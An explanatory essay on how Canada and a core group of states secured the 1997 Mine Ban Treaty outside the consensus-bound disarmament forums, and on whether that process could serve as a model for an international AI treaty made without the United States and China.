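# The Ottawa Process for the Mine Ban Treaty as a model for an AI treaty

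## Landmines, treaty forums and the comparison with AI

The Mine Ban Treaty is a 1997 agreement whose members commit never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. A small group of governments led by Canada secured the treaty in fourteen months without their agreement, after talks in the usual disarmament forum had ended well short of a ban. Diplomats call the negotiation the Ottawa Process, after the city where it began and ended, and it has become the standard example of a treaty made without the great powers. Some advocates of an international agreement on artificial intelligence now cite it as a model.

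The comparison between landmines and AI is about treaty procedure, since the objects themselves have almost nothing in common. It concerns who can block a treaty and how much a treaty can achieve when the strongest states don't join.

### Why mines outlast wars

The treaty's formal title begins *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its trigger, as a mine built to explode when a person touches it or comes near, with enough force to disable, wound or kill. The definition excludes mines meant to explode under a vehicle, even those with an anti-handling device, which detonates the mine if somebody tampers with it.

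Unlike a rifle, a mine remains dangerous after the soldiers go home, and it goes off under a farmer's foot as readily as an infantryman's. Mines are cheap, and armies have laid them in large numbers since the Second World War. In Cambodia, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*, an estimated six million are still in the ground, and mines have killed or injured 65,000 people since 1979, half of them children. Soldiers usually kept no records of where they laid mines, so the six million figure is rough and clearance is slow.

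Besides killing and injuring people, landmines delay reconstruction and keep refugees from going home. So the Mine Ban Treaty, as well as banning their use, requires each member to destroy its stockpile within four years and clear the mined land under its control within ten. A member can ask the others for more time for clearance.

### How states make a treaty

A treaty normally begins with a mandate, a decision by some body of states to open negotiations on a given subject. Many disarmament proposals stop at this stage. If there is a mandate, a government or the official who chairs the talks then writes a draft text for the others to debate. Austria did this for the landmine treaty, and its first draft borrowed heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention and from earlier talks on mines (Maslen and Herby, 1998, *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*). Maslen and Herby both attended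 the negotiations on behalf of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

Next the negotiating states adopt the text, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), an international conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Outside a conference, all the states that took part in the drafting must consent. International law therefore does not require a treaty conference to reach consensus, and states that negotiate by consensus have chosen that rule and could choose another.

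States can sign a treaty after it is adopted, but for most large treaties signature alone does not bind them. A state that signs subject to ratification shows that it intends to proceed and must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It becomes bound by ratifying. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

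A treaty does not bind the states that ratify it until it enters into force, on terms set out in its text. The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 ratifications and took effect on 1 March 1999. Some treaties also require ratification by particular kinds of states. The Mine Ban Treaty did not, so no military power could delay it by staying out. An AI treaty would involve the same choice, and requiring American and Chinese ratification would give each of those governments a veto over its entry into force.

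Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a treaty made without the great powers would not bind them. Its rules can bind outsiders only if they become customary law, the body of rules that states come to recognise as binding through practice.

### The consensus rule and the two Geneva forums

Most disarmament bodies decide by consensus, which is a weaker standard than unanimity. A decision passes if no state formally objects, so a government can let a text through while disliking much of it, but a single objection blocks it. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), written from inside the UN's disarmament office, presents the case for the rule, which is that arms control affects every state's security and many governments think that only an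 outcome they have all accepted will be credible enough to carry out. The paper also reports the complaint, which Mexico has pressed especially hard, that consensus has become a veto in practice. The veto covers procedure as well as substance, so a single government can prevent talks from starting. Governments that share the objector's view can also keep quiet and let it take the blame.

The Conference on Disarmament is the extreme case. States set it up in Geneva in 1979 as the world's single forum for negotiating disarmament treaties, and it has 65 members, according to *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, credits the forum and its predecessors with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the convention against biological weapons, among others. The last treaty its members negotiated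 was the nuclear test ban of 1996, which they could not adopt by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and the Assembly adopted it over India's opposition. Ebo and Prizeman write that more than 25 years have passed since then without substantive negotiations.

The other forum is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with five protocols, each dealing with one kind of weapon or hazard. One of them, as UNODA notes, banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them. So a consensus forum can act on a new technology before it is used, at least when no powerful state wants to keep it. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 members in March 2025, including the United States, Russia and China. This broad membership is the forum's main attraction, but it comes with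 the members' habit of deciding by consensus.

In May 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reached a compromise on landmines. They agreed to prohibit mines that detectors cannot find, and to allow mines that neither destroy nor deactivate themselves only in fenced, marked and monitored areas. More than 40 states already wanted a complete ban but had no way of getting one through the CCW.

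Thirty years later, the same forum is the main venue for talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision at that moment. The November 2026 round ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that members will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to both American and Russian opposition.

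Supporters of a blocked treaty have ways to get around a consensus rule. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria used the rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty at its negotiating conference. Supporters then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. This approach requires a finished text. If negotiations have never begun, supporters need a new venue, and they can ask the Assembly to open one or set one up themselves.

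### The Ottawa Process in brief

Canada and its partners set up their own forum, the Ottawa Process, which ran from October 1996 to December 1997 outside the standing disarmament forums. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched it by inviting governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been written. A core group of states steered the work. The treaty's official history, *Adoption of the Convention*, lists ten: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. They worked with the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition that six non-governmental organisations had started in 1992. At the final negotiating conference, in Oslo, only governments that had already endorsed a total ban could vote, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority if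 they failed to reach consensus. The ICRC, the ICBL and the remaining governments attended as observers. The United States asked for exceptions, failed to get them and did not sign. In Ottawa, 121 governments signed the treaty by Maslen and Herby's count, or 122 according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

### What an AI treaty might cover

Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, pursue three separate aims. The landmine precedent suits some of them much better than others.

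The most modest option is a set of common rules for AI used on members' territory. Members might agree, for instance, that no company may offer a frontier model to their citizens before outside testers have examined it, or that companies must report serious accidents. Governments can enforce these rules without help from the United States or China, because a foreign company that wants customers in a country has to obey that country's law. But the company can also decide that the market isn't worth the trouble and leave, and the rules would not cover a model that it trains and runs only in its home country.

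A treaty could instead control inputs. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical goods that officials can count, license and track in a way they cannot track software. Members would agree on who may buy the chips or the machines that make them, and on what large data centres must disclose. Which states join would matter a great deal. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using lithography machines from ASML, in the Netherlands. A treaty that included the Netherlands would have some control over the supply. Taiwan would be harder to include because most governments do not recognise it as a state.

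The most ambitious aim is a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Members would promise not to build it and, in stronger versions, to act together against anyone who tried. The comparison with mines is weakest here. A country that stops laying mines and clears its fields makes its own people safer even if no other country does the same. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, promising not to build it does not protect a country's people from what others build.

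For now, the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, make the strongest models, though Google's AI laboratory has its headquarters in London. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind, and developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in Paris, are further back.

Ebo and Prizeman suggest that more flexible voting could plausibly win broad endorsement for some norms of the laws of war, but that measures on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states concerned. Rules for AI on members' own territory seem closer to the laws-of-war norms, since members can carry them out alone. A ban on superintelligence seems closer to the nuclear measures. Controls on inputs could resemble either, depending on who holds the bottlenecks and whether they join.

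The ICRC replied to this during the landmine talks, telling governments that treaties have often changed the conduct of states that opposed them. Maslen and Herby give the example of dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. Two of the major powers voted against prohibiting them in 1899, but the vast majority of states have observed the prohibition. This is a real precedent, but probably a weak one for superintelligence, because armies lost very little by giving up expanding bullets, whereas frontier AI companies expect far more capable AI to be enormously valuable to whoever has it first.

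Governments outside the United States and China could start negotiating an AI treaty now, under voting rules they choose themselves, and treaty law would not prevent them. The states of the Ottawa Process wrote a useful treaty on mines without those two countries, but it is much less certain that an AI treaty written without the two AI superpowers would do any good.

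## How Canada moved the landmine talks out of the consensus forums

The break with the consensus forums began in Geneva on 3 May 1996, when members of the CCW ended a review conference by adopting a new version of the treaty's protocol on mines. The new protocol set clearly better rules for armies than the old one. It banned undetectable mines, covered civil wars as well as wars between states, made whoever laid a minefield responsible for clearing or maintaining it, and required governments to punish people who broke the rules. *Towards Ottawa*, a paper by Naidoo and McMillin (1997) for South Africa's Institute for Security Studies, lists these changes and several more.

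The improvements did not satisfy the more than 40 governments that wanted a total ban, partly because of how the protocol was drafted. It defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, and the ICBL objected that many mines have two purposes. An army could lay a mine that would kill anyone who stepped on it and claim that its primary purpose was to destroy tanks. Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* (summer 1997) repeats a campaigner's example from Britain, where the government had reclassified one of its anti-personnel mines as "a runway denial mine". The protocol also left armies almost free to use "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time.

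A deeper complaint was that soldiers do not follow rules of this kind. The ICRC had studied 26 conflicts and found few cases in which armies used anti-personnel mines consistently with international law, or even with their own doctrine. Those armies were fighting under older and looser rules, so the study did not directly test the new protocol. But the new rules were stricter and more complicated, and soldiers in combat would probably not have found them easier to obey. Erosion can also carry mines out of even a well-marked minefield. And since governments could go on making and storing most types of mine, there would always be a supply to sell for use in other wars.

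Very little of this support for a ban reached the negotiating text. Wurst reports that only four states at the review conference backed language calling for a comprehensive ban, a tenth of the number that said they wanted one. The consensus rule probably explains much of the gap, since states had little reason to fight for a clause that any opponent could block.

As the conference closed, the Canadian delegation announced that Canada would host a meeting of pro-ban states later in the year. Canada's government had only recently come to this position and had been divided about it. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins 1998), a review of the first books and articles on the subject, describes how Axworthy's predecessor as foreign minister, André Ouellet, came to think it futile to pay for clearing mines while armies were laying new ones. The defence minister refused to destroy Canada's stockpile and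 would accept only a moratorium on exports. Ouellet then said publicly that mines should be banned everywhere, calling this a "personal view". Robert Lawson, a desk officer at the foreign ministry, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, a coalition of campaign groups, whose members flooded Ouellet's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy.

### Axworthy's challenge

The Ottawa conference ran from 3 to 5 October 1996. Fifty countries took part in full and another 24 sent observers, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*. The participants, who included the United States, Britain and France, agreed on the Ottawa Declaration, which committed them to "the earliest possible conclusion" of a legally binding ban. (The Humanitarian Practice Network's early 1997 report, *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*, counts 48 supporters instead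 of 50.) The declaration contained no date, and the United States had been unwilling to accept one.

In his closing speech, Axworthy invited the governments in the room to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. They had no warning of this, and no body of states had given Canada a mandate to do it. According to Mines Action Canada's *canada made history*, few of those present had expected the meeting to agree on a new treaty.

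Even governments that wanted a ban had reasons to think the date was unrealistic. As Maslen and Herby point out, only about 50 governments had publicly supported a worldwide ban, and diplomats widely thought the protocol they had finished in May was the toughest agreement then possible. Axworthy was proposing to go much further in little more than a year, and there was no draft treaty yet.

Lawson, who stayed with the issue under Axworthy, later described the reaction in a chapter written with three colleagues, which Collins quotes. The UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and the ICBL endorsed the challenge immediately, and Axworthy received a standing ovation, which Lawson and colleagues note campaigners seldom give a foreign minister. Many diplomats doubted that moving so fast was wise and disliked "the unilateralist nature of Canada's gambit". Lawson and colleagues concede that even many supporters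 of a ban were sceptical. As Canadian officials describing their own minister's success, they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these doubts. Two leaders of Mines Action Canada saw some irony in the applause, because campaign groups usually object when a government acts alone.

The Americans were angry. Christopher Kirkey, whose talk is summarized in the Wilson Center's *Global Land Mine Elimination and the Ottawa Convention*, said that officials in the State and Defense departments felt broadsided. The date would have required the United States to give up its mines much sooner than it was ready to, and the State Department in particular thought that Canada had damaged the trust between the two countries. In Kirkey's view, Canada had not considered the effect on relations. That may be true, but if Canada had asked first, the United States, which had just declined to accept a deadline, would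 presumably have declined again in private. Axworthy would then have had to drop the idea or defy an ally that had already said no.

Collins writes that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council were on record as opposing the Ottawa Process as the way to reach a ban. Three of them had just signed the Ottawa Declaration. At least officially, they objected to the process and its speed rather than the goal.

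### The vote in the General Assembly

On 4 November 1996, a month after Axworthy's speech, the United States submitted a resolution on banning anti-personnel mines to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to United Nations records. The resolution had 115 co-sponsors, and the full Assembly adopted it on 10 December as resolution 51/45S. It urged states to "pursue vigorously" a legally binding ban and to finish negotiating "as soon as possible".

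Histories of the treaty disagree about the vote count. Maslen and Herby give 157 votes in favour, while the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website gives 155. The UN's verbatim record of the meeting confirms 155 in favour, with none against and 10 abstentions. According to a note under the tally, Bangladesh and Belgium later told the UN Secretariat that they had meant to vote in favour, which presumably explains the figure of 157. Belgium was a member of the core group and was about to host one of its main conferences, so its missing vote was evidently a mistake.

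Belarus, China, Cuba, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Syria and Turkey abstained. The United States, Britain, France and India voted yes. But the key sentence set no date or place for the talks, so a government could support it and still want to negotiate later or somewhere other than Ottawa. The vote helped Canada by putting almost the whole UN membership behind the goal of a ban, but it did not reliably predict who would sign one. According to ICBL's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the UNGA Mine Ban Treaty Resolution*, the United States has abstained on every Assembly resolution about the finished treaty.

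### From Vienna to Brussels

After the Ottawa conference, the core group began to meet informally and divided the work. Austria wrote the treaty text, and Belgium took on the conference's official follow-up. Norway agreed to host the final negotiation in September 1997, and Canada would host the signing. Germany offered to hold a meeting on verification, though it appears only on a longer list of core states and not on the usual list of ten. None of the ten states on the usual list had nuclear weapons or a permanent seat on the Security Council. They came from four continents, and four of them, Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway, were military allies of the United States.

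The timetable was tight, with a large meeting about every two months in the first half of 1997. The attendance figures for that year come from Maslen and Herby.

| Meeting | Date | Governments present | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 3–5 October 1996 | 50, plus 24 observers | Ottawa Declaration and Axworthy's challenge |
| Vienna | 12–14 February 1997 | 111 | First Austrian draft |
| Bonn | 24–25 April 1997 | 121 | Verification |
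| Brussels | 24–27 June 1997 | 156, of which 97 signed the declaration | Sending the draft to Oslo |

Austria was circulating a first draft through its embassies by November 1996, within weeks of Axworthy's speech. The draft was cautious in one respect, as it kept the word "primarily" from the CCW's definition. Opinion at Vienna was about evenly divided on whether to change this. The ICRC and the ICBL pressed hard for the word's removal, and over the following weeks more of the active governments came to agree. Austria's second draft, dated 14 March, dropped the word.

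Armies often fit anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, and removing the word "primarily" meant that a treaty against anti-personnel mines might cover these mines as well. So Austria added an explicit exemption for them. The wording came from a statement that Germany and more than 20 other delegations had made at the CCW conference to explain how they understood "primarily". The ICBL worried that the exemption would weaken the ban, since some anti-vehicle mines endanger civilians in much the same way. Wurst's explanation for the exemption is that many of the governments then supporting the treaty would have left if it had covered anti-tank mines.

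The deadlines also grew longer. The first draft gave members one year to destroy their stockpiles and five years to clear mined land, while the third, ready in mid-May, gave them three years and ten. Between the second and third drafts, after governments at Bonn had split over how much checking the treaty needed, Austria also removed the terms "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection". The resulting text had 20 articles on fewer than ten pages, compared with 172 pages for the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of Austria's models.

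This drafting method was probably as important as the voting rules. Governments gave Austria their comments, and Austria decided how to use them after checking with the core group, so no single government could hold up the text over a phrase it disliked. The ICBL had drafted its own treaty, and the Austrian text included parts of it. Lawson told Wurst that letting campaigners so far into the negotiations "breaks many of the rules of diplomacy".

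Attendance grew faster than support for a ban. Governments could attend without committing to anything, and some came to argue against a ban or to watch the others. The Arms Control Association reported that at one of the drafting meetings before Brussels, only about half of the 34 opening statements supported a total ban, and that most of those came from Latin American, African and Asian countries.

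Much of the recruiting therefore took place at regional meetings. Eleven African states had gone to Ottawa in October 1996. In May 1997 the Organisation of African Unity held a continental conference on mines at Kempton Park, South Africa, where most participants backed the Ottawa Process, and the ICRC added six more African states to its list of governments that favoured a ban. By September, 32 African states were at the Oslo negotiations. Mines endangered many of these governments' own people; Naidoo and McMillin count 18 of the continent's 53 countries as mine-affected.

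Governments had to commit themselves at Brussels, because only those that endorsed the Brussels Declaration could vote at Oslo. The declaration set out three elements of a treaty: a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stockpiled and cleared mines, and international help with clearance. Signatories also accepted the Austrian draft as the basis for negotiation and confirmed the goal of signing in Ottawa by the end of the year. Unlike the treaty that followed, the declaration left out help for people injured by mines and did not oblige governments to clear mined land, only to destroy the mines they did clear.

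Ninety-seven governments signed. Counts of those present vary slightly (156 in Maslen and Herby, 153 in Wurst and 154 on the treaty's website), but all three sources agree on the 97. Most of the heavily mined countries signed, as did the main European producers of mines and 13 of NATO's 16 members, all but the United States, Greece and Turkey. Russia sent an observer for the first time, and China stayed away from the process altogether. India, Pakistan, both Koreas and most of the Middle East also did not sign. Support had fallen by more than a third since the Assembly vote six months earlier, but these 97 governments had agreed to a text and a date.

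### The rival track in the Conference on Disarmament

Meanwhile, several governments, most importantly the United States and Russia, were trying to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, France and Britain wanted the Conference to start with a ban on exports and transfers and leave the rest for later. Belgium, Austria and Ireland firmly supported the Ottawa route. Most western governments formally held that they would not oppose talks in the Conference as long as these complemented the Ottawa Process.

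Ralph Earle, a senior American arms control official, made the case for the Conference in a speech there on 31 July 1997. He noted that more than half of its members had not endorsed the Brussels Declaration, and that those countries had half or more of the world's population, economic output and past use of mines. He argued that a treaty they had helped to negotiate would take longer but would cover the main producers and exporters. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, had said the previous autumn that major producers would be unlikely to join a treaty they had not helped to write, and that without them it would be "senseless".

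This is a serious argument, and supporters of an AI treaty without the United States and China will have to answer it too. Wurst offered two replies. The first was that states sometimes join treaties they did not help draft, as China and France joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it took them nearly 25 years. The second was that every country that signed the ban would stop importing mines, so the producers outside it would lose customers and be left mostly with mines for use at home, where governments tend to be more careful. The second reply is a good one for mines, but it applies much less well to frontier AI, where a company may gain most from a model that it trains and uses in its own country.

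The Conference also had the wrong members for a humanitarian problem. Its 61 states included the main mine producers but few of the most heavily mined countries, and excluded Mozambique and Angola, for instance.

The larger obstacle was the consensus rule. Some members did not want to discuss a ban at all. Others, particularly non-aligned states, wanted the Conference to deal with nuclear disarmament first or at the same time, which the United States strongly opposed. Mexico, a member of the Ottawa Process's core group, was among those that put nuclear disarmament first. The American plan therefore needed the agreement of governments that opposed a ban and of at least one that was negotiating a ban elsewhere. The Humanitarian Practice Network reported that some commentators suspected the plan was meant to stall, but it could hardly have moved quickly even if every government behind it was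 sincere.

On 26 June 1997, while 97 governments were preparing to sign the declaration in Brussels, the Conference took its first step on mines by appointing an Australian ambassador, John Campbell, to hold consultations on a possible mandate. Wurst called these "talks about having talks". Syria's delegate had to leave the room so that the others could reach consensus even on this. The session ended on 10 September, and the next began in January 1998, more than a month after the signing in Ottawa.

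Members of the Conference never negotiated a treaty on mines, and the track did not keep its own supporters. Only three NATO members stayed out of the Brussels Declaration, so France and Britain must both have signed it, within months of promoting their slower plan.

### Why governments left the CCW

Governments had worked under the CCW's consensus rule since 1980, so the rule alone does not explain why they walked away from the CCW in 1996. Cottrell (2009), in *Legitimacy and Institutional Replacement*, argues that the CCW had lost legitimacy, meaning the belief that an institution ought to be obeyed. On this account, campaigners in many countries spent years undermining the CCW's standing. As they succeeded, governments shifted from asking how to control the use of mines to asking how to get rid of them, and a treaty designed for control no longer seemed the right forum.

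This fits the complaints about the amended protocol, many of which were objections to regulating mines instead of banning them. Naidoo and McMillin report the view that the protocol made mines more respectable by setting out when an army may use them. A simpler explanation fits about as well. By 1996 enough governments supported a ban to make a treaty among themselves worth having, and Canada had offered them somewhere to negotiate it. Both probably mattered, but the evidence does not separate their effects, because the campaign that discredited the CCW was also recruiting the governments that left it.

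Cottrell calls what happened "replacement", which is accurate only for the states that joined the new treaty. Russia, China and Pakistan had agreed to the amended protocol and remained under its rules after the others adopted the ban. The pro-ban governments also stayed in the CCW, and many later used it to seek limits on autonomous weapons.

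## How the campaign made landmines a humanitarian question

The campaign for a ban grew out of work with injured people. In 1991 the Washington-based Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German medical charity Medico International agreed to build an international coalition against mines. In October 1992 they launched the ICBL with four other organisations: Handicap International in France, the Mines Advisory Group in Britain, and Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights in the United States. Staff of these groups fitted artificial limbs, cleared mines or documented abuses in war. By late 1999 the ICBL had more than 1,400 member organisations in about 90 countries, according to Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000). Rutherford is a political scientist who is sympathetic to the campaigners and testified alongside them at a US Senate hearing on mines in 1994.

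The ICRC came to support a total ban in February 1994, after its hospitals had treated growing numbers of mine casualties. It wanted much the same treaty as the ICBL but pursued it differently. As a neutral body, it avoided attacking particular governments. Its professional officers worked with armed forces on the laws of war, and Maslen and Herby write that this gave it access to military circles that campaigners often lacked. The ICBL could criticise governments by name. At the CCW conferences, it gave journalists a "good guy" list of governments that supported a ban, from which they could infer which governments did not.

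Campaigners also took part in the negotiations. Canada put members of Mines Action Canada on its delegations to the CCW in 1995 and 1996, and the coalition's chair, Valerie Warmington, was an official Canadian delegate at Oslo. The ICBL and the ICRC could propose wording as observers at Oslo, but campaigners had to wait in the corridors during some expert meetings.

The political scientist Maxwell Cameron, whose work Collins reviews, doubts that working this closely with governments made the campaigners easier to manage, because groups such as Mines Action Canada got what they had asked for point by point. They also kept criticising their government partners. When Canada leaned towards giving the United States more time at Oslo, Warmington alerted colleagues at home, and they issued a press release accusing Canada of "selling out".

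### Victims and numbers

American officials publicly treated mines as a security matter until January 1991, when the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children told the Senate about survivors in camps on the Cambodian border. A study published that year counted more than 30,000 amputees among Cambodia's 8.5 million people, or about one person in 280. ICRC hospitals used 103 units of blood for every 100 mine injuries, compared with 45 for every 100 wounded patients overall. Campaigners brought survivors to hearings and conferences to speak for themselves.

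This evidence let aid agencies, churches and development ministries take part in a debate that defence ministries had previously controlled. A general could dismiss a surgeon's opinion about how to defend a border, but had to take seriously what the surgeon said about amputations.

Many of the campaign's figures for mines in the ground were far too high. One early estimate for Afghanistan was 35 million. Later estimates were 10 million, but even that would have required Soviet forces to lay about 3,000 mines a day for nine years. A Red Cross deminer calculated that the figure for Angola implied four jumbo jets full of mines landing every day for 20 years. Rutherford contrasts an initial estimate of nine million Iraqi mines from the 1991 Gulf War with a later survey's figure of about 1.7 million. An ICRC news release decades afterwards still put the number at nearly nine million.

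Few people questioned such figures until shortly before the treaty was signed. The humanitarian case still holds, because the errors mostly concern the number of mines rather than the number of victims. The usual estimate of 26,000 people killed or injured each year was also rough, but hospitals and surveys of amputees provided independent evidence that the harm was very large.

### Whether the mines were worth having

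At first, armies felt little need to defend the weapon. Military experts convened by the ICRC in January 1994 agreed unanimously that mines were legitimate and that no viable alternative existed. They blamed the crisis on irregular fighters and said that their own forces used mines responsibly. Governments made similar arguments at the CCW review conference, mostly without offering evidence. The ICRC then looked for research on how well anti-personnel mines had worked in past wars and found almost none.

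The ICRC therefore commissioned its own study, *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996). Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and former UN adviser on mine clearance, wrote most of it. The study covered 26 conflicts and found few armies using mines lawfully, and no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome.

In the 1970s Rhodesia's security forces laid a 359-kilometre minefield against guerrillas but could not watch its whole length, and the guerrillas got through with shovels. South African planners abandoned a proposed 30-kilometre minefield in Namibia in 1988, partly because they thought an enemy could get round it in half an hour. India and Pakistan came closest to using mines as military manuals intended. They mapped their minefields and cleared them soon after their wars, but the mines still made only a marginal difference.

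Mines also hurt the armies that laid them. *In Its Own Words* (Human Rights Watch, 1997), which draws on US Army archives, cites the Army's estimate that 90 per cent of the mines and booby traps used against its troops in Vietnam were American or had American parts. It also attributes a third of all American casualties in Vietnam to mines and booby traps. *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines* (Roy and Friesen, 1999) gives much lower figures of up to 11 per cent of deaths and 15 per cent of wounds.

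By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the ICRC study's conclusion that the harm to people far outweighed the mines' limited usefulness. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the Gulf War, had called for a ban in an open letter to President Clinton in April 1996. This military support made it easier for politicians to back a ban. Canada's foreign ministry promoted the ICRC study as a military point of view while the country's defence ministry opposed a ban. South Africa's defence minister told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had greatly influenced his government's decision.

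The study has weaknesses. The ICRC had supported a ban for two years before the study appeared, and Blagden used only open sources. More importantly, the study asked whether mines had decided wars, a test that is hard for any single weapon to pass. Armies usually claimed only that mines slow an attacker and save some of the defenders' lives.

Roy and Friesen, who worked for Canada's defence department, reached a more mixed verdict after Canada had given up anti-personnel mines. They concluded that mines did not win wars but did make movement difficult for small units and affect the pace of operations. They also concluded that determined attackers could get through, and that a combination of other weapons could be at least as effective.

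The ICRC's favourite recent example is Iraq. *Measured in decades* (2026) points out that coalition forces breached the minefields around Baghdad within hours in 2003. Roy and Friesen describe a similar failure in 1991, but they attribute it partly to Iraqi troops who barely patrolled or defended their barriers and partly to the coalition's superior equipment and air power. The Iraqi cases are therefore little evidence of how a well-defended minefield would perform against a weaker attacker.

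### The Korean objection

The United States rested much of its case on that kind of minefield. At a May 1996 briefing, the White House presented the problem as a conflict between eliminating mines and the war plan for defending South Korea. The White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997) gives the full argument. Seoul, with more than ten million people, is 27 miles from the demilitarized zone, and nearly a million North Korean troops were stationed on the other side. South Korean soldiers guarded the existing minefields, which were fenced and marked with warning signs. According to the White House, these minefields did not endanger local civilians. If war came, American forces would lay more mines to delay the attack until aircraft and reinforcements arrived. Any they left unmarked would self-destruct within 15 days.

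In July 1997, 24 retired four-star generals wrote to Clinton to defend self-destructing mines, and said that American and allied casualties might rise by as much as 35 per cent without them. *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997) reports that the generals attributed this figure to unnamed studies. The serving Joint Chiefs of Staff also defended the mines.

Campaigners had their own evidence from Korea. James Hollingsworth, a former commander of American troops there, had signed the 1996 letter supporting a ban. Army records from the Korean War (1950–53) showed that American minefields had killed American soldiers, and the ICRC study reports that Chinese troops regularly dug up the UN side's mines to use the explosives. According to Roy and Friesen, mines helped in that war when troops combined them with barbed wire, machine guns and mortars, but could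 not stop a massed infantry attack.

This does not really refute the American argument. As a Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, "Land mines don't stop troops; all they do is slow them down." Seoul is so close to the border that even a short delay might save many lives. However, the evidence suggests that an army with enough other weapons could have achieved much of the same delay without mines, though switching would have taken time and money.

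### Who had to make the case

The ICBL never denied that mines could be useful in some situations, so it did not need to win the argument over Korea. It argued that their usefulness was too small to justify the harm, and drew on the legal rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This stretched the rule somewhat, because the rule covers particular attacks and the campaign applied it to a whole type of weapon. But a commander who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it ten years later, so it is hard to see how anyone could apply the rule mine by mine.

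Campaigners also argued that mines are indiscriminate because they cannot tell a soldier from a child. Robert Sherman, an American arms control official, pointed out that no shell or bomb can either, but he conceded that mines cause many civilian casualties because they last so long after a war.

Once the victims were visible and officers had publicly doubted the value of landmines, governments that wanted to keep them had to justify doing so. In 1994 military experts could simply state that mines were necessary. By 1997 the United States was citing distances and troop numbers to defend their use, mainly on the Korean Peninsula, where it aimed to have alternatives by 2006. The pressure to justify mines was political, since the CCW still allowed armies to use most kinds.

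Opponents of a ban rarely disputed that mines caused suffering. They expressed sympathy for the victims and then explained why they needed the mines, which Rutherford calls incoherent. That criticism is a little unfair, because a government can sincerely want every country to give up a weapon and still refuse to go first, although that position was difficult to defend in front of amputees.

Marshall Beier and Ann Denholm Crosby, whom Collins also reviews, thought the campaign had conceded too much. They objected that the ICRC had accepted the armies' own terms by debating whether mines were militarily useful and suggesting alternatives. They were right that the campaign did not challenge war itself. This probably helped it, since governments could agree to a ban by giving up one weapon without otherwise changing how they planned to fight.

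### A humanitarian treaty with little checking

The treaty's preamble begins with the people whom mines kill and maim. Members that are able to must help with survivors' medical care and their social and economic reintegration. The earlier treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons contain no such obligation. The ICRC had asked for help with care and rehabilitation, and the ICBL added reintegration.

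Governments did not accept all of the campaign's reasoning. Austria's first draft prohibited the use of mines on the grounds that they were "excessively injurious" and had indiscriminate effects. Some governments complained that this implied they had already been breaking the law, so Austria removed the explanation but kept the prohibition.

The humanitarian framing had its largest effect on verification, which divided governments at both the Vienna and Bonn meetings. Under an arms control treaty, a state gives up a weapon because its rivals are doing the same, so it needs to know whether they are cheating. But under humanitarian law, a state that agrees not to shoot prisoners does not normally make this conditional on inspecting other countries' prison camps. Governments that saw the ban as arms control wanted detailed checks like those in earlier disarmament treaties, while those that saw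 it as humanitarian law thought a clear rule mattered much more.

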